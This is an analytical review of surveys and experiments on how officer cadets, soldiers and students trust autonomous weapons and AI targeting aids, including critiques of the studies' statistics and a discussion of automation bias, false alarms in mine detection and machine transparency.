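In early 2019, more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered a survey about autonomous weapons. The robots in the questions were hypothetical. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) said they believed it was then the largest survey of serving personnel on the subject. Almost all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about 27% were women. The army accounted for 45% of respondents, the air force for 33% and the navy for 22%.

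The survey described four teams of people and robots on a combat mission and asked respondents whether they would be willing to deploy with each.

| What the robot does | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|
| Nothing without an operator, who controls every function | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6% |
| Preprogrammed decisions to use force in predefined areas | about 32% |
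| Decisions to use force as a fully autonomous weapon | about 47% |

The last two figures are calculated from others in the article. In the third scenario, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing and 16.6% were unsure, which leaves about 32%. The fourth figure is the average of the three services' answers, weighted by size.

Willingness drops sharply between the second row and the third, where the robot begins to decide about force. Even so, 13.2% were fully willing to deploy with the most autonomous robot, only slightly fewer than the 15.8% for the third scenario. A small group apparently did not mind how much the robot decided for itself.

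Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their figures by service don't support this. They report that 41.9% of navy, 48.2% of army and 50% of air force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, which is roughly half the cohort. There would be a majority if the undecided counted as unwilling, or if the figures by service accidentally left out the "somewhat unwilling".

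Galliott and Wyatt also give considerable weight to the 27 respondents who were reluctant to deploy with a robot under complete human control. Australian forces already use comparable equipment, such as remotely operated gun turrets on armoured vehicles, so they suggest that the word "robot" alone caused some of the unease. That could be right, but a few of the 800 students may instead have misread the question or answered carelessly, and 27 is about what one might expect from that. Asking half the students about a "remote turret" and the other half about a "robot" would have separated the two explanations.

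Differences in the survey questions may explain why civilians seem more hostile to autonomous weapons than the cadets. A separate 2019 survey of 1,000 Australians for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about the use of such weapons in general, and 59% opposed it, 16% supported it and 25% were unsure. The cadets were asked whether they would go on a mission with one. A cadet might object to a weapon in principle and still deploy with it as part of the job.

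### Did the navy midshipmen differ?

Navy midshipmen were somewhat more open to autonomy than the other cadets. They were notably more willing to deploy with the second kind of robot, and in the third scenario only 7.8% refused outright, compared with 14% of army cadets and 9.3% of air force cadets. They were also more uncertain about the two most autonomous robots, so part of their lower opposition was indecision. They were more likely than the others to call the listed benefits important.

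The differences are small for a group of about 180 midshipmen. In the fourth scenario, navy opposition was about 7 percentage points below the average of the other two services, but the margin of error was about 8 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the third scenario, the gap between navy and army refusals was a little larger than chance would usually produce, but with four scenarios, three services and several possible answers, at least one gap that large is likely to occur by chance.

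If there is a real difference, life at sea probably didn't cause it, because the respondents had mostly trained alongside the other two services and had seen little of their own service. People who choose the navy may already differ from people who choose the army. The two groups may also have interpreted the scenarios differently. An army cadet could picture leading a platoon with an armed robot walking behind it, while a midshipman might have pictured a machine on the other side of a hull.

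The midshipmen's answers can't substitute for sailors' answers, but some of the midshipmen will by now be junior officers in a navy that is introducing uncrewed vessels. Surveying the same people again would show whether their opinions changed after they worked with the equipment.

### What the cadets wanted from the machines

The survey listed ten possible benefits and 13 risks, and respondents rated how much each one affected their willingness to deploy.

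Respondents most often valued autonomous systems for protecting people. Between 83% and 89% said it was important that the systems might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians, but less than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. Only 26.5% considered lower costs important, although defence planners often give them as a reason to buy such systems.

Among the risks, 86% of respondents rated targeting accuracy as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control and 59.4% unclear accountability. Army cadets worried most about safety and accuracy. Rating scales like this make it easy to call everything important, and few future officers would rate safety as unimportant. A harder question would have made them choose between, for example, a robot that identifies targets more accurately and one that an operator can stop more quickly.

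In a 2021 article on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that ease of use would be less of a barrier for these future leaders than reliable, transparent decision processes and the ability to monitor the system. Respondents considered five ways for an operator to keep track of a robot:

1. finding out who authorised its actions
2. receiving a description of what it plans to do
3. seeing how much risk it will take in a targeting decision
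4. confirming that it has understood a command
5. seeing how confident it is in the decisions behind its actions

For the officers interviewed at the Naval Postgraduate School, by contrast, ease of use mattered at every level of automation. The two results are compatible. The Australians were thinking about weapons, where a wrong decision could kill somebody, and most had never struggled with a bad menu on a night watch, as an officer with ten years of service probably has. Ease of use also affects monitoring, because an operator can't monitor a robot whose warnings are buried three screens deep.

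Of the 365 army cadets, 189 were unwilling, somewhat unwilling or unsure about the robot in the third scenario. Galliott and Wyatt worry that soldiers are unlikely to trust a machine if their lieutenant won't deploy with it, and that the platoon may leave it behind even if doctrine requires its use.

Researchers are still publishing on this group. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021) compares their opinions with the academic debate about autonomous weapons. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) examine, among other things, whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out the mission themselves. The 2025 chapter almost certainly uses the 2019 answers rather than a newer survey.

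### Soldiers at US Army exercises

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes four questionnaires from the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons. Between December 2023 and September 2024, the center's researchers used them to survey more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, after exercises and online.

| Subject | Respondents | Form of the questions |
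|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous lethal weapons | 88 | 15 open questions |
| Robots on the battlefield, armed or not | 140 | 10 statements to agree or disagree with |
| How confident an AI must be before a soldier acts | 22 | 18 questions about people, four-legged robots and vehicles as targets |
| The same, under strict and permissive rules for opening fire | 10 | 16 questions, as a pilot test |

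The four numbers add up to 260, so some people must have filled in more than one questionnaire if there were not many more than 130 respondents. The researchers collected little information about the respondents, and the answers can't be sorted by rank or by experience with robots. Respondents who attended an exercise where robots appeared had not necessarily operated one.

Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would use one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and attack by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that searches for targets than with AI that shoots at them. Most encouraged developing autonomous weapons and expected them to make units deadlier and safer, but they did not see the machines as teammates or substitutes for human soldiers.

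The soldiers' doubts were mostly practical. They mentioned malfunctions, weather, batteries, network connections and events that nobody had programmed for. They judged the weapon as a whole, so good software would not make up for a robot getting stuck in mud. They hoped the robot would reduce their workload, but they also expected to stay near it and watch it closely in case it went wrong, which would add to their work.

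Before using such a weapon, respondents wanted to know how it told friend from foe and how often it had failed on similar missions. Commanders especially wanted to try it themselves in bad conditions. The next best evidence was the word of soldiers who had done so, and respondents also asked for test results from people with no stake in the weapon. Mezzacappa and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this, since they work for an organisation that develops weapons. They also admit that their questions were hard to read and did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough.

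### Why 90% is a poor specification

In their written answers, soldiers demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. In the questionnaires about AI confidence, they wanted the system to report at least 60% confidence before they acted, and the average answer was between 70% and 80%. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution with these numbers because so few people answered, and there are other reasons to hesitate before copying them into a contract.

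In a hypothetical but reasonable example, if ten soldiers' answers averaged 75% and typically differed from that average by 15 points, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. The true average among similar soldiers might then be 65% or 85%, and a weapon set to one would be very different from a weapon set to the other. With 22 soldiers, the margin would be about 7 points.

The soldiers' demand for 90% "accuracy" would be too vague even if it came from a larger sample. Suppose a sensor watches 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 belong to the enemy, and classifies 90% of each group correctly. It labels 45 enemy vehicles as hostile, along with 95 that belong to friends or civilians. The sensor meets the 90% demand, but more than two thirds of its "hostile" labels are wrong. A useful requirement would set separate limits for missed enemies and for friends or civilians mistaken for enemies,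 and say how common each group is expected to be.

A program's reported confidence can differ from its accuracy. It may report 80% confidence and be right only 60% of the time, particularly in weather unlike any in its training data. Soldiers who ask for 80% confidence presumably want the program to be right four times out of five, but the reported figure does not establish that unless engineers have checked it against real results.

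The right threshold also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the target is an enemy, W the harm from acting against the wrong target, and M the harm from failing to act against a real enemy. Acting is better than waiting when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 90%. If the enemy is about to overrun the position and both mistakes are equally bad, it falls to 50%. Turning a camera towards a possible target does little harm if the target is innocent, so an even lower threshold would do. The soldiers answered questions about several stages, from finding a target to attacking it, and an average across those stages may not suit any single stage.

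No test can demonstrate 100% accuracy, just as the flawless flight tests of Auto GCAS could not rule out rare failures. A weapon that never fired would guarantee no friendly fire, but that isn't what the soldiers meant. These thresholds also don't account for how well people do the same job. If a tired soldier at night is right 80% of the time, requiring 90% from a machine could mean rejecting one that is more accurate than the soldier.

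Designers can still learn from the demand for perfection that one attack on a friendly patrol could end the use of a system that had worked hundreds of times, and that soldiers want a reliable way to stop the system. They could rely on these questionnaires more as evidence that a stop button is needed than as a guide to the exact level of reliability required.

### Opinions from 2026

Ukrainian soldiers have by far the most experience of this kind of war, but most of their published opinions come from press interviews rather than surveys. Some are enthusiastic, including one who told Radio Svoboda's Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) that AI targeting was "super" because it could see a target from a kilometre away when the operator could not. eNCA's *'People, not robots'* (2026) reported that soldiers were defending the human role in August as ground robots joined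 combat missions. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reported that others said in October that the decision to attack stays with people.

Drone operators in Ukraine already hand over part of the task. Software can lock on to a target and fly a drone through the last few hundred metres, as the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An improvement that large explains why operators would see the software as useful, and it gives them a reason to switch it on even without any particular faith in AI.

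An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* described recognition software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the choice of target to a machine. 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has also warned about losing control of autonomous AI drones. These accounts fit the Australian cadets' answers well. In both, acceptance drops when the machine begins to decide about force. But soldiers who speak to reporters are not a random sample, and they may be unwilling to say publicly that a machine chose whom to kill.

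Newer surveys elsewhere cover different questions. In a 2026 poll by Finland's officers' union and MTV Uutiset, well over half of the officers who answered thought their forces were up to date on drones, and just under a third disagreed. The poll measured confidence in the Finnish armed forces rather than willingness to use a particular drone. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, examines how trust forms as armed forces adopt uncrewed aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point with the American public, but it measures trust in AI with general statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting", which a cadet could agree with and still refuse to let a drone pick a target.

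Researchers could survey Ukrainian drone operators about software they had used that week, asking how often they switched on the automatic lock, how often they took back control, and what happened the last time the lock failed. The researchers could then compare the answers with the drones' flight logs. Units would have good reasons to keep much of that information secret while the war continues.

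## Survey experiments with officers and cadets

Galliott and Wyatt suspected that the word "robot" had put off some of the Australian cadets, but their survey couldn't test this because every cadet read the same word. A survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, could have tested it.

Suppose 200 officers read about an armed drone, and a computer randomly gives half of them a version in which a person supervises the drone and the other half a version in which nobody does. The two halves should contain similar numbers of pilots, submariners, enthusiasts and sceptics, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If average trust differs between the halves by more than chance would normally produce, supervision caused the difference.

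Random assignment covers only the details that the researcher varies. It doesn't cover respondents' age, education or career, so a finding that better-educated officers trust AI less would still be a correlation.

### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania, where he teaches, and at the Naval War College in Rhode Island. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, assigned them at random to five groups. One group read a baseline description of a military technology that uses AI. The other four read versions that differed in the decisions the AI helped to make and in who oversaw it. He gave each combination a name:

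| Decisions | A person oversees | A machine oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical, on the battlefield | Centaur | Minotaur |
| Strategic, about the whole war | Mosaic | Singleton |

The officers then rated their trust in and support for the technology from one to five. Trust was 18.8% lower for singleton warfare than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3% lower. For mosaic warfare, trust was 10.5% lower. Officers apparently minded strategic advice from AI less when a person kept control of it.

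Officers supported minotaur warfare, in which a machine directs soldiers, ships or aircraft in combat, more than the other three kinds, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and worries that officers feel obliged to embrace a way of fighting that they don't believe in. He discussed a possible cause with Sparrow and Henschke in a 2024 podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, arguing that senior officers have been "enculturated" to support such technology because their leaders keep describing it as game-changing.

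The gap between officers' support and their trust may also have a less worrying explanation. In this survey, trust meant believing that the technology would reliably do what it should, while support is closer to a judgement about whether the military should have it. An officer could doubt the current version but still want the service to adopt the technology, because they expect testing to remove its faults or fear that China will field it first. It would be more alarming if officers wanted to send machines they distrusted into combat soon. Researchers could find out by asking separate questions about developing, testing and deploying the technology.

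The experiment also did not vary pressure from above, so it can't show that such pressure caused the gap. Lushenko could test his explanation by having half of the officers read a general's endorsement first.

Some of his other findings are correlations. Officers trusted AI more if they saw a moral duty to use it abroad or feared falling behind other countries, and less if they had more education. The last correlation doesn't show whether education makes officers sceptical or sceptical officers seek more education.

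### How a conjoint experiment works

Five groups are enough to compare two features with two versions each, but a real weapon has many more features. Testing every combination of nine features with three versions each would take 3⁹, or 19,683, groups. A conjoint experiment avoids this by showing each respondent several invented systems, with every feature of each system chosen at random. The researcher then compares averages across all the answers.

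In this invented example, officers rate their trust in systems from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). The systems vary in only two attributes. Each cell is the average of 100 ratings.

| | A person supervises | Fully autonomous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Maximum precision | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.55 | |

The averages at the edges are called marginal means. Systems with a supervisor average 0.70 and fully autonomous ones 0.55, whatever their precision. The difference is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, of full autonomy:

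AMCE = average trust with full autonomy − average trust with supervision = 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15

The experiment assigned precision at random, so supervised systems were no more precise on average than autonomous ones, and the −0.15 reflects autonomy alone. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of maximum precision is 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15.

An AMCE depends on the mix of systems in the experiment. In the table, full autonomy lowers trust by 0.20 when precision is moderate but by only 0.10 when precision is at its maximum. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a navy that would buy only highly precise systems.

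The average can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten officers rate their trust on a five-point scale scored from 0 to 1. Autonomy lowers two of them from strong trust to strong distrust (−1 each), raises six by one step (+0.25 each) and leaves two unchanged. The average effect is −0.05, although most of the officers trust the autonomous system more.

### Nine attributes and nearly 100 officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with officers from the same colleges in the same month. The officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces used a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied in platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, friendly lives saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and which other country had adopted it.

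In his earlier account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko reported that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings. His margins of error take into account that one officer's nine answers tend to resemble each other. He also showed each officer the same scenario at the beginning and end, and 87% of the paired answers agreed.

The main effects appear here on his scale from 0 to 1 and as points on the five-point scale that the officers used.

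| Change in the invented system | Effect on trust, 0 to 1 | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
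| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Lushenko describes these as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings. A change of −0.31 therefore means that the average rating fell by a little more than one step on the scale, not that 31% fewer officers trusted the system.

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, nearly three times that of precision. Officers gave lower ratings to any system that killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted precision above 95% from strike systems if no human could be held accountable.

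Officers trusted systems that shared control between a person and the AI more than manually operated ones, perhaps because they saw little point in an AI that leaves all the work to its operator. They trusted fully autonomous systems least, and objected to full autonomy most strongly when the system carried out strikes. The Australian cadets, by contrast, were most willing to deploy with a robot that a person controlled completely.

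Lushenko emphasises international oversight more than his evidence supports. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The officers wanted the technology to be regulated but, on average, cared little who regulated it. They also cared little whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China, France or Saudi Arabia also had it.

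He counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. The nine attributes required at least 22 comparisons, so about two would pass that test by chance even if none of the attributes mattered to the officers. The effects of civilian casualties, precision and autonomy are far too strong to be due to chance. The smaller effects, such as a 0.05 rise in trust when the system protected forces instead of striking targets, need confirmation.

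Lushenko analyses the two colleges together, so the experiment provides no evidence that they differed. A comparison would probably have been too imprecise to detect any but a large difference. If half of the officers came from each college, the published margins imply that any difference between the colleges in the effect of an attribute would have a margin of about 0.09 either way, which is as large as the whole effect of full autonomy. The scenarios also suited Army officers better than naval officers, because they concerned Army forces and included no ship or submarine.

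### Battlefield or war room?

The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. The Modern War Institute account presents the same experiment as evidence about trust in machines "on the battlefield", which fits the questions better. The officers read about a technology's platform, its precision and the number of casualties, and the scenario did not mention advising a president or a general on whether to escalate.

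Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over between levels of war because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategy. He invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. This is worth doing because, in his own five-group experiment, the officers' support for machine oversight depended heavily on whether the decisions were tactical or strategic. Until the survey is repeated, the casualty and precision results are better evidence of officers' attitudes toward weapons than toward programs that make strategic recommendations, such as a blockade.

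### Cadets who accept less precision

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets rated more than 4,000 hypothetical systems. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

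If these cadets keep their views, a lieutenant may accept a targeting system that a colonel would reject. Experience, as well as age, could explain the difference. The colonels had decades of service, and many war college students have taken part in decisions about drone strikes, so they may find it easier to picture the people a system might misidentify. Surveying the cadets again after ten years of service would help separate the effect of experience from that of growing up with digital technology.

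*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), a fuller study by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examined the assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in war. The 2026 article cites it as evidence that service members don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast, Lushenko said their research found that cadets "can be trained" to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. A single round of answers is weak evidence that training would have this effect, because it can't show how the same cadets would answer after more training.

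Sparrow was wary of deferring to young people just because they know the technology. He said that people who grew up with it may have learned that the old fears were silly, or may have stopped noticing that the fears were right. Even if we knew which was true, we would learn little about how well a cadet would judge a particular targeting system.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, recorded what cadets did with advice, which is a closer measure of reliance than a rating of trust. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 West Point cadets to ask for volunteers, offering a tiny amount of extra credit, and 236 completed the task in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of them 25 or younger and with some university education.

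The task went as follows:

1. The participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. Five practice rounds followed, with feedback and no time limit.
3. In each of ten test rounds, the participant had ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The first five rounds were easier.
4. In most rounds, advice then arrived from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The participant read that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Chance decided whether the advice was right.
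5. The participant kept the original answer or changed it.

Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. The study's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but by either measure cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
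| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither the cadets nor the public cared much whether the adviser was a machine or a person. The cadets responded to how much testing the adviser was said to have had, while the public hardly did. Considering testing would be sensible in service, but it didn't help in the experiment because chance determined whether the advice was right, regardless of how the adviser was described.

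The public switched far more often than the cadets, even though the two groups had similar general attitudes to AI. On an index of trust in AI from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The researchers measured errors in the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, where participants could check the answer themselves. They counted switching to a wrong answer as automation bias and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

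| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages for automation bias look low partly because they include rounds with correct advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

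The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. The researchers say they tested only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but their totals don't fit that description. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds. About 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, so we would expect about 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

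The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they disagreed with the correct advice in only about 60 of the 258, far fewer than the 229 supposed rejections. Most of the 229 were probably cases where a cadet kept a right answer that the algorithm had confirmed. The study therefore doesn't establish that cadets reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, or that they reject good advice as often as the public does.

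The difference in automation bias is more solid, because those 20 and 143 cases required an actual switch to a wrong answer. Its cause is harder to establish, because the study randomized the advice but not who attended West Point. The cadets were more often men, took the survey three years later and had passed a selective admission process. They were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

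After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and experience with it, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so skill could still explain some of the remaining gap.

Cadets knew more about AI and had used it more than the public, but in the adjusted comparison this background had no significant effect on automation bias. That counts against the idea that people who use AI more will catch more of its mistakes. Military training remains a possible explanation, but the study did not test it because all the cadets had been trained. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the cadets' training is probably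 not representative of the military. Researchers could test the effect of training directly by giving half of a new class a lesson on automation bias before the task and the other half the lesson afterwards.

### Ten rounds without an enemy

Cadets in this experiment faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. In real operations, fear and fatigue could lead operators to trust automation too little or too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down, whereas over-reliance on automation contributed to Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey also omits the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

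The advice in the West Point task was wrong about half the time, an error rate no navy would accept in a system it bought. The results therefore probably understate automation bias among operators of real systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a system identify 500 aircraft correctly has much more reason to stop checking it than a cadet who first used it ten minutes ago. The task also could not detect errors of omission, in which an operator misses a threat because the machine gave no warning.

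It is reasonable to ask war college officers about adopting a system because they will help make such decisions, but few of them will operate it. The cadets may one day use something similar as Army officers. None of these experiments tested sailors on equipment from their own ship.

An exercise at the Army War College came a little closer to real use because students worked with real software. Lushenko said in the podcast that one group planned an operation without AI, another used AI to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. The staff concluded that students needed experience of their own to recognise bad output. This was a teaching exercise rather than a controlled experiment.

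Evidence from the field is scarce. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools may be why. A navy could collect better evidence during ordinary training by inserting a few deliberate errors into the advice operators see, recording who catches them, and repeating the test after six months of use.

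## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, explanation and workload

Mines are rare and missing one can sink a ship, so a navy may sensibly buy a mine detector whose alarms are wrong more than nine times out of ten. The advice in the West Point task was wrong far less often. Researchers have tested in the laboratory how people work with such detectors, and whether explanations, friendlier descriptions or higher stakes change how people treat a machine's advice. Most participants were students.

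### Why most mine alarms are false

Minehunting ships and underwater vehicles use sonar to make images of the seabed. A solid object reflects sound strongly and blocks it from reaching the seabed behind, so it shows up as a bright patch with a dark shadow. A rock of the right size can look much like a mine. Recognition software searches the images for patches and shadows that resemble a mine's and draws a rectangle around each one for an operator to examine.

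Engineers choose how closely an object must resemble a mine before the software marks it. If they relax this threshold, the software catches more mines that are half buried or lie at an odd angle, but it also marks more rocks. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that engineers usually relax it because missing a mine is much worse than checking a harmless object.

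Suppose the sonar finds 1,000 objects, 10 of which are mines, and the detector marks 90% of the mines. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the detector marks as mines.

| | 10% false-alarm rate | 20% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, of 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless objects marked, of 990 | 99 | 198 |
| Total alarms | 108 | 207 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.3% | 4.3% |

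In the first column, only one alarm in 12 is a mine. This share is smaller than in the example of the 90% accurate sensor because mines are rarer here than enemy vehicles were there. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were mines, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. An operator who has just dismissed thirty rocks in a row may start to dismiss alarms without looking, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect.

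### Seventy students looking for mines

Knocton and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms on 70 people from Dalhousie University in Canada, who were 20 years old on average and received psychology course credit. None was a trained sonar operator. The experiment took place no later than July 2020, when Knocton's thesis on it, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, appeared.

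The participants played a naval commander and looked at seabed images, half of which contained an artificial mine. They clicked on the mine or on a "no mine" button. They judged two sets of 50 images on their own and two sets of 100 with recognition software, which the researchers configured differently for each set.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
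| Missed mines, in 50 images with one | 11 | 5 |
| Images judged correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |

A randomly chosen half of the participants heard the false-alarm rate before each set. They also heard that the commander had chosen the setting, and were told how it would affect the number of mines found.

Doubling the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to trust. Telling participants the rate had a modest but significant effect on trust (p = 0.040, about 6% of the variation). Participants who did not know the rate became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more alarms. Informed participants kept roughly the same threshold for reporting a mine at both false-alarm rates.

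The software did not make participants more accurate. On their second attempt without it, after some practice, they judged 84% of the images correctly, compared with 81% or 82% when they used it. The software alone would have scored 83%. When it had the higher false-alarm rate, participants were also significantly less confident and worse at distinguishing mines from the background than on their second attempt without it.

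Trust may have held up despite twice as many false alarms because the participants received no feedback during the test and probably mistook many false alarms for mines. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, knows at once when an automatic recovery was unnecessary. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to spot more of the software's errors, so operators' trust could fall faster than the students' did.

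The informed group received a reason for the false alarms as well as a number, and either could have raised their trust. They trusted the software more but did not use it any better, so it would be wrong to say that the information calibrated their trust.

In a minefield like the one in the earlier table, moving from the experiment's low setting to its high one would result in about 1.2 more mines found and about 119 more false alarms, or roughly 100 false alarms for every extra mine. The high setting is probably worth using in a harbour that tankers must use for months, but a task force with two hours to get through a strait might choose the low one.

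### Analysts who knew how often the alarms were right

A smaller, older experiment did use serving experts. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 Israeli Air Force analysts whose job was to interpret radar images. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and simulated software marked some as targets. The researchers told the analysts what share of the marks were right, the figure that falls to 8% or 4% in the mine example.

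| Share of marks that were right | Targets found with software | Targets found without | Harmless objects chosen with software | Harmless objects chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

The software changed how willing the analysts were to call an object a target, but did not significantly change how well they distinguished targets from other objects. With the best software, they found more targets and made more false identifications. With the worst, they became so cautious that they found fewer targets than they did unaided.

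The study tested only 12 analysts, and they viewed radar images of vehicles rather than sonar images of mines. But if operators react in the same way to alarms that are right only one time in 12, they could dismiss real mines along with the rocks. The informed students in Canada showed no such caution, perhaps because the share of correct alarms fell only from 87% to 79% and nobody told them that figure. Knocton and colleagues suggest telling operators the share of correct alarms in future experiments. The Israeli results are a reason for a navy to try this in training before displaying the figure on a screen.

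### Showing a machine's reasons

Another way to help operators judge a machine is to show them how it reached its decision. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tried this for the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014 or early 2015. Forty-five college students each watched a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about what the vehicle was doing and why.

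Fifteen students saw only the vehicle's current status, with coloured icons for its battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. Another 15 also saw the reasons for its behaviour, shown as map zones marked for shelling, radio jamming or bad ground. The last 15 saw all of this, plus a forecast of the vehicle's condition at the end of the route and how certain each zone was.

| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecast |
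|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (maximum 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (maximum 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Correct answers to questions that all three displays could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |

Trust rose only among the students who saw reasons without a forecast. The difference between the groups in how trust changed was just significant on one questionnaire (p = 0.045) but not on a second (p = 0.677). Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

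When asked why the vehicle's condition had worsened, students who had the reasons on their screens scored 86%, while those who had only the status icons, which did not contain the answer, scored 31%. The three groups scored about the same on questions that all of them had the information to answer.

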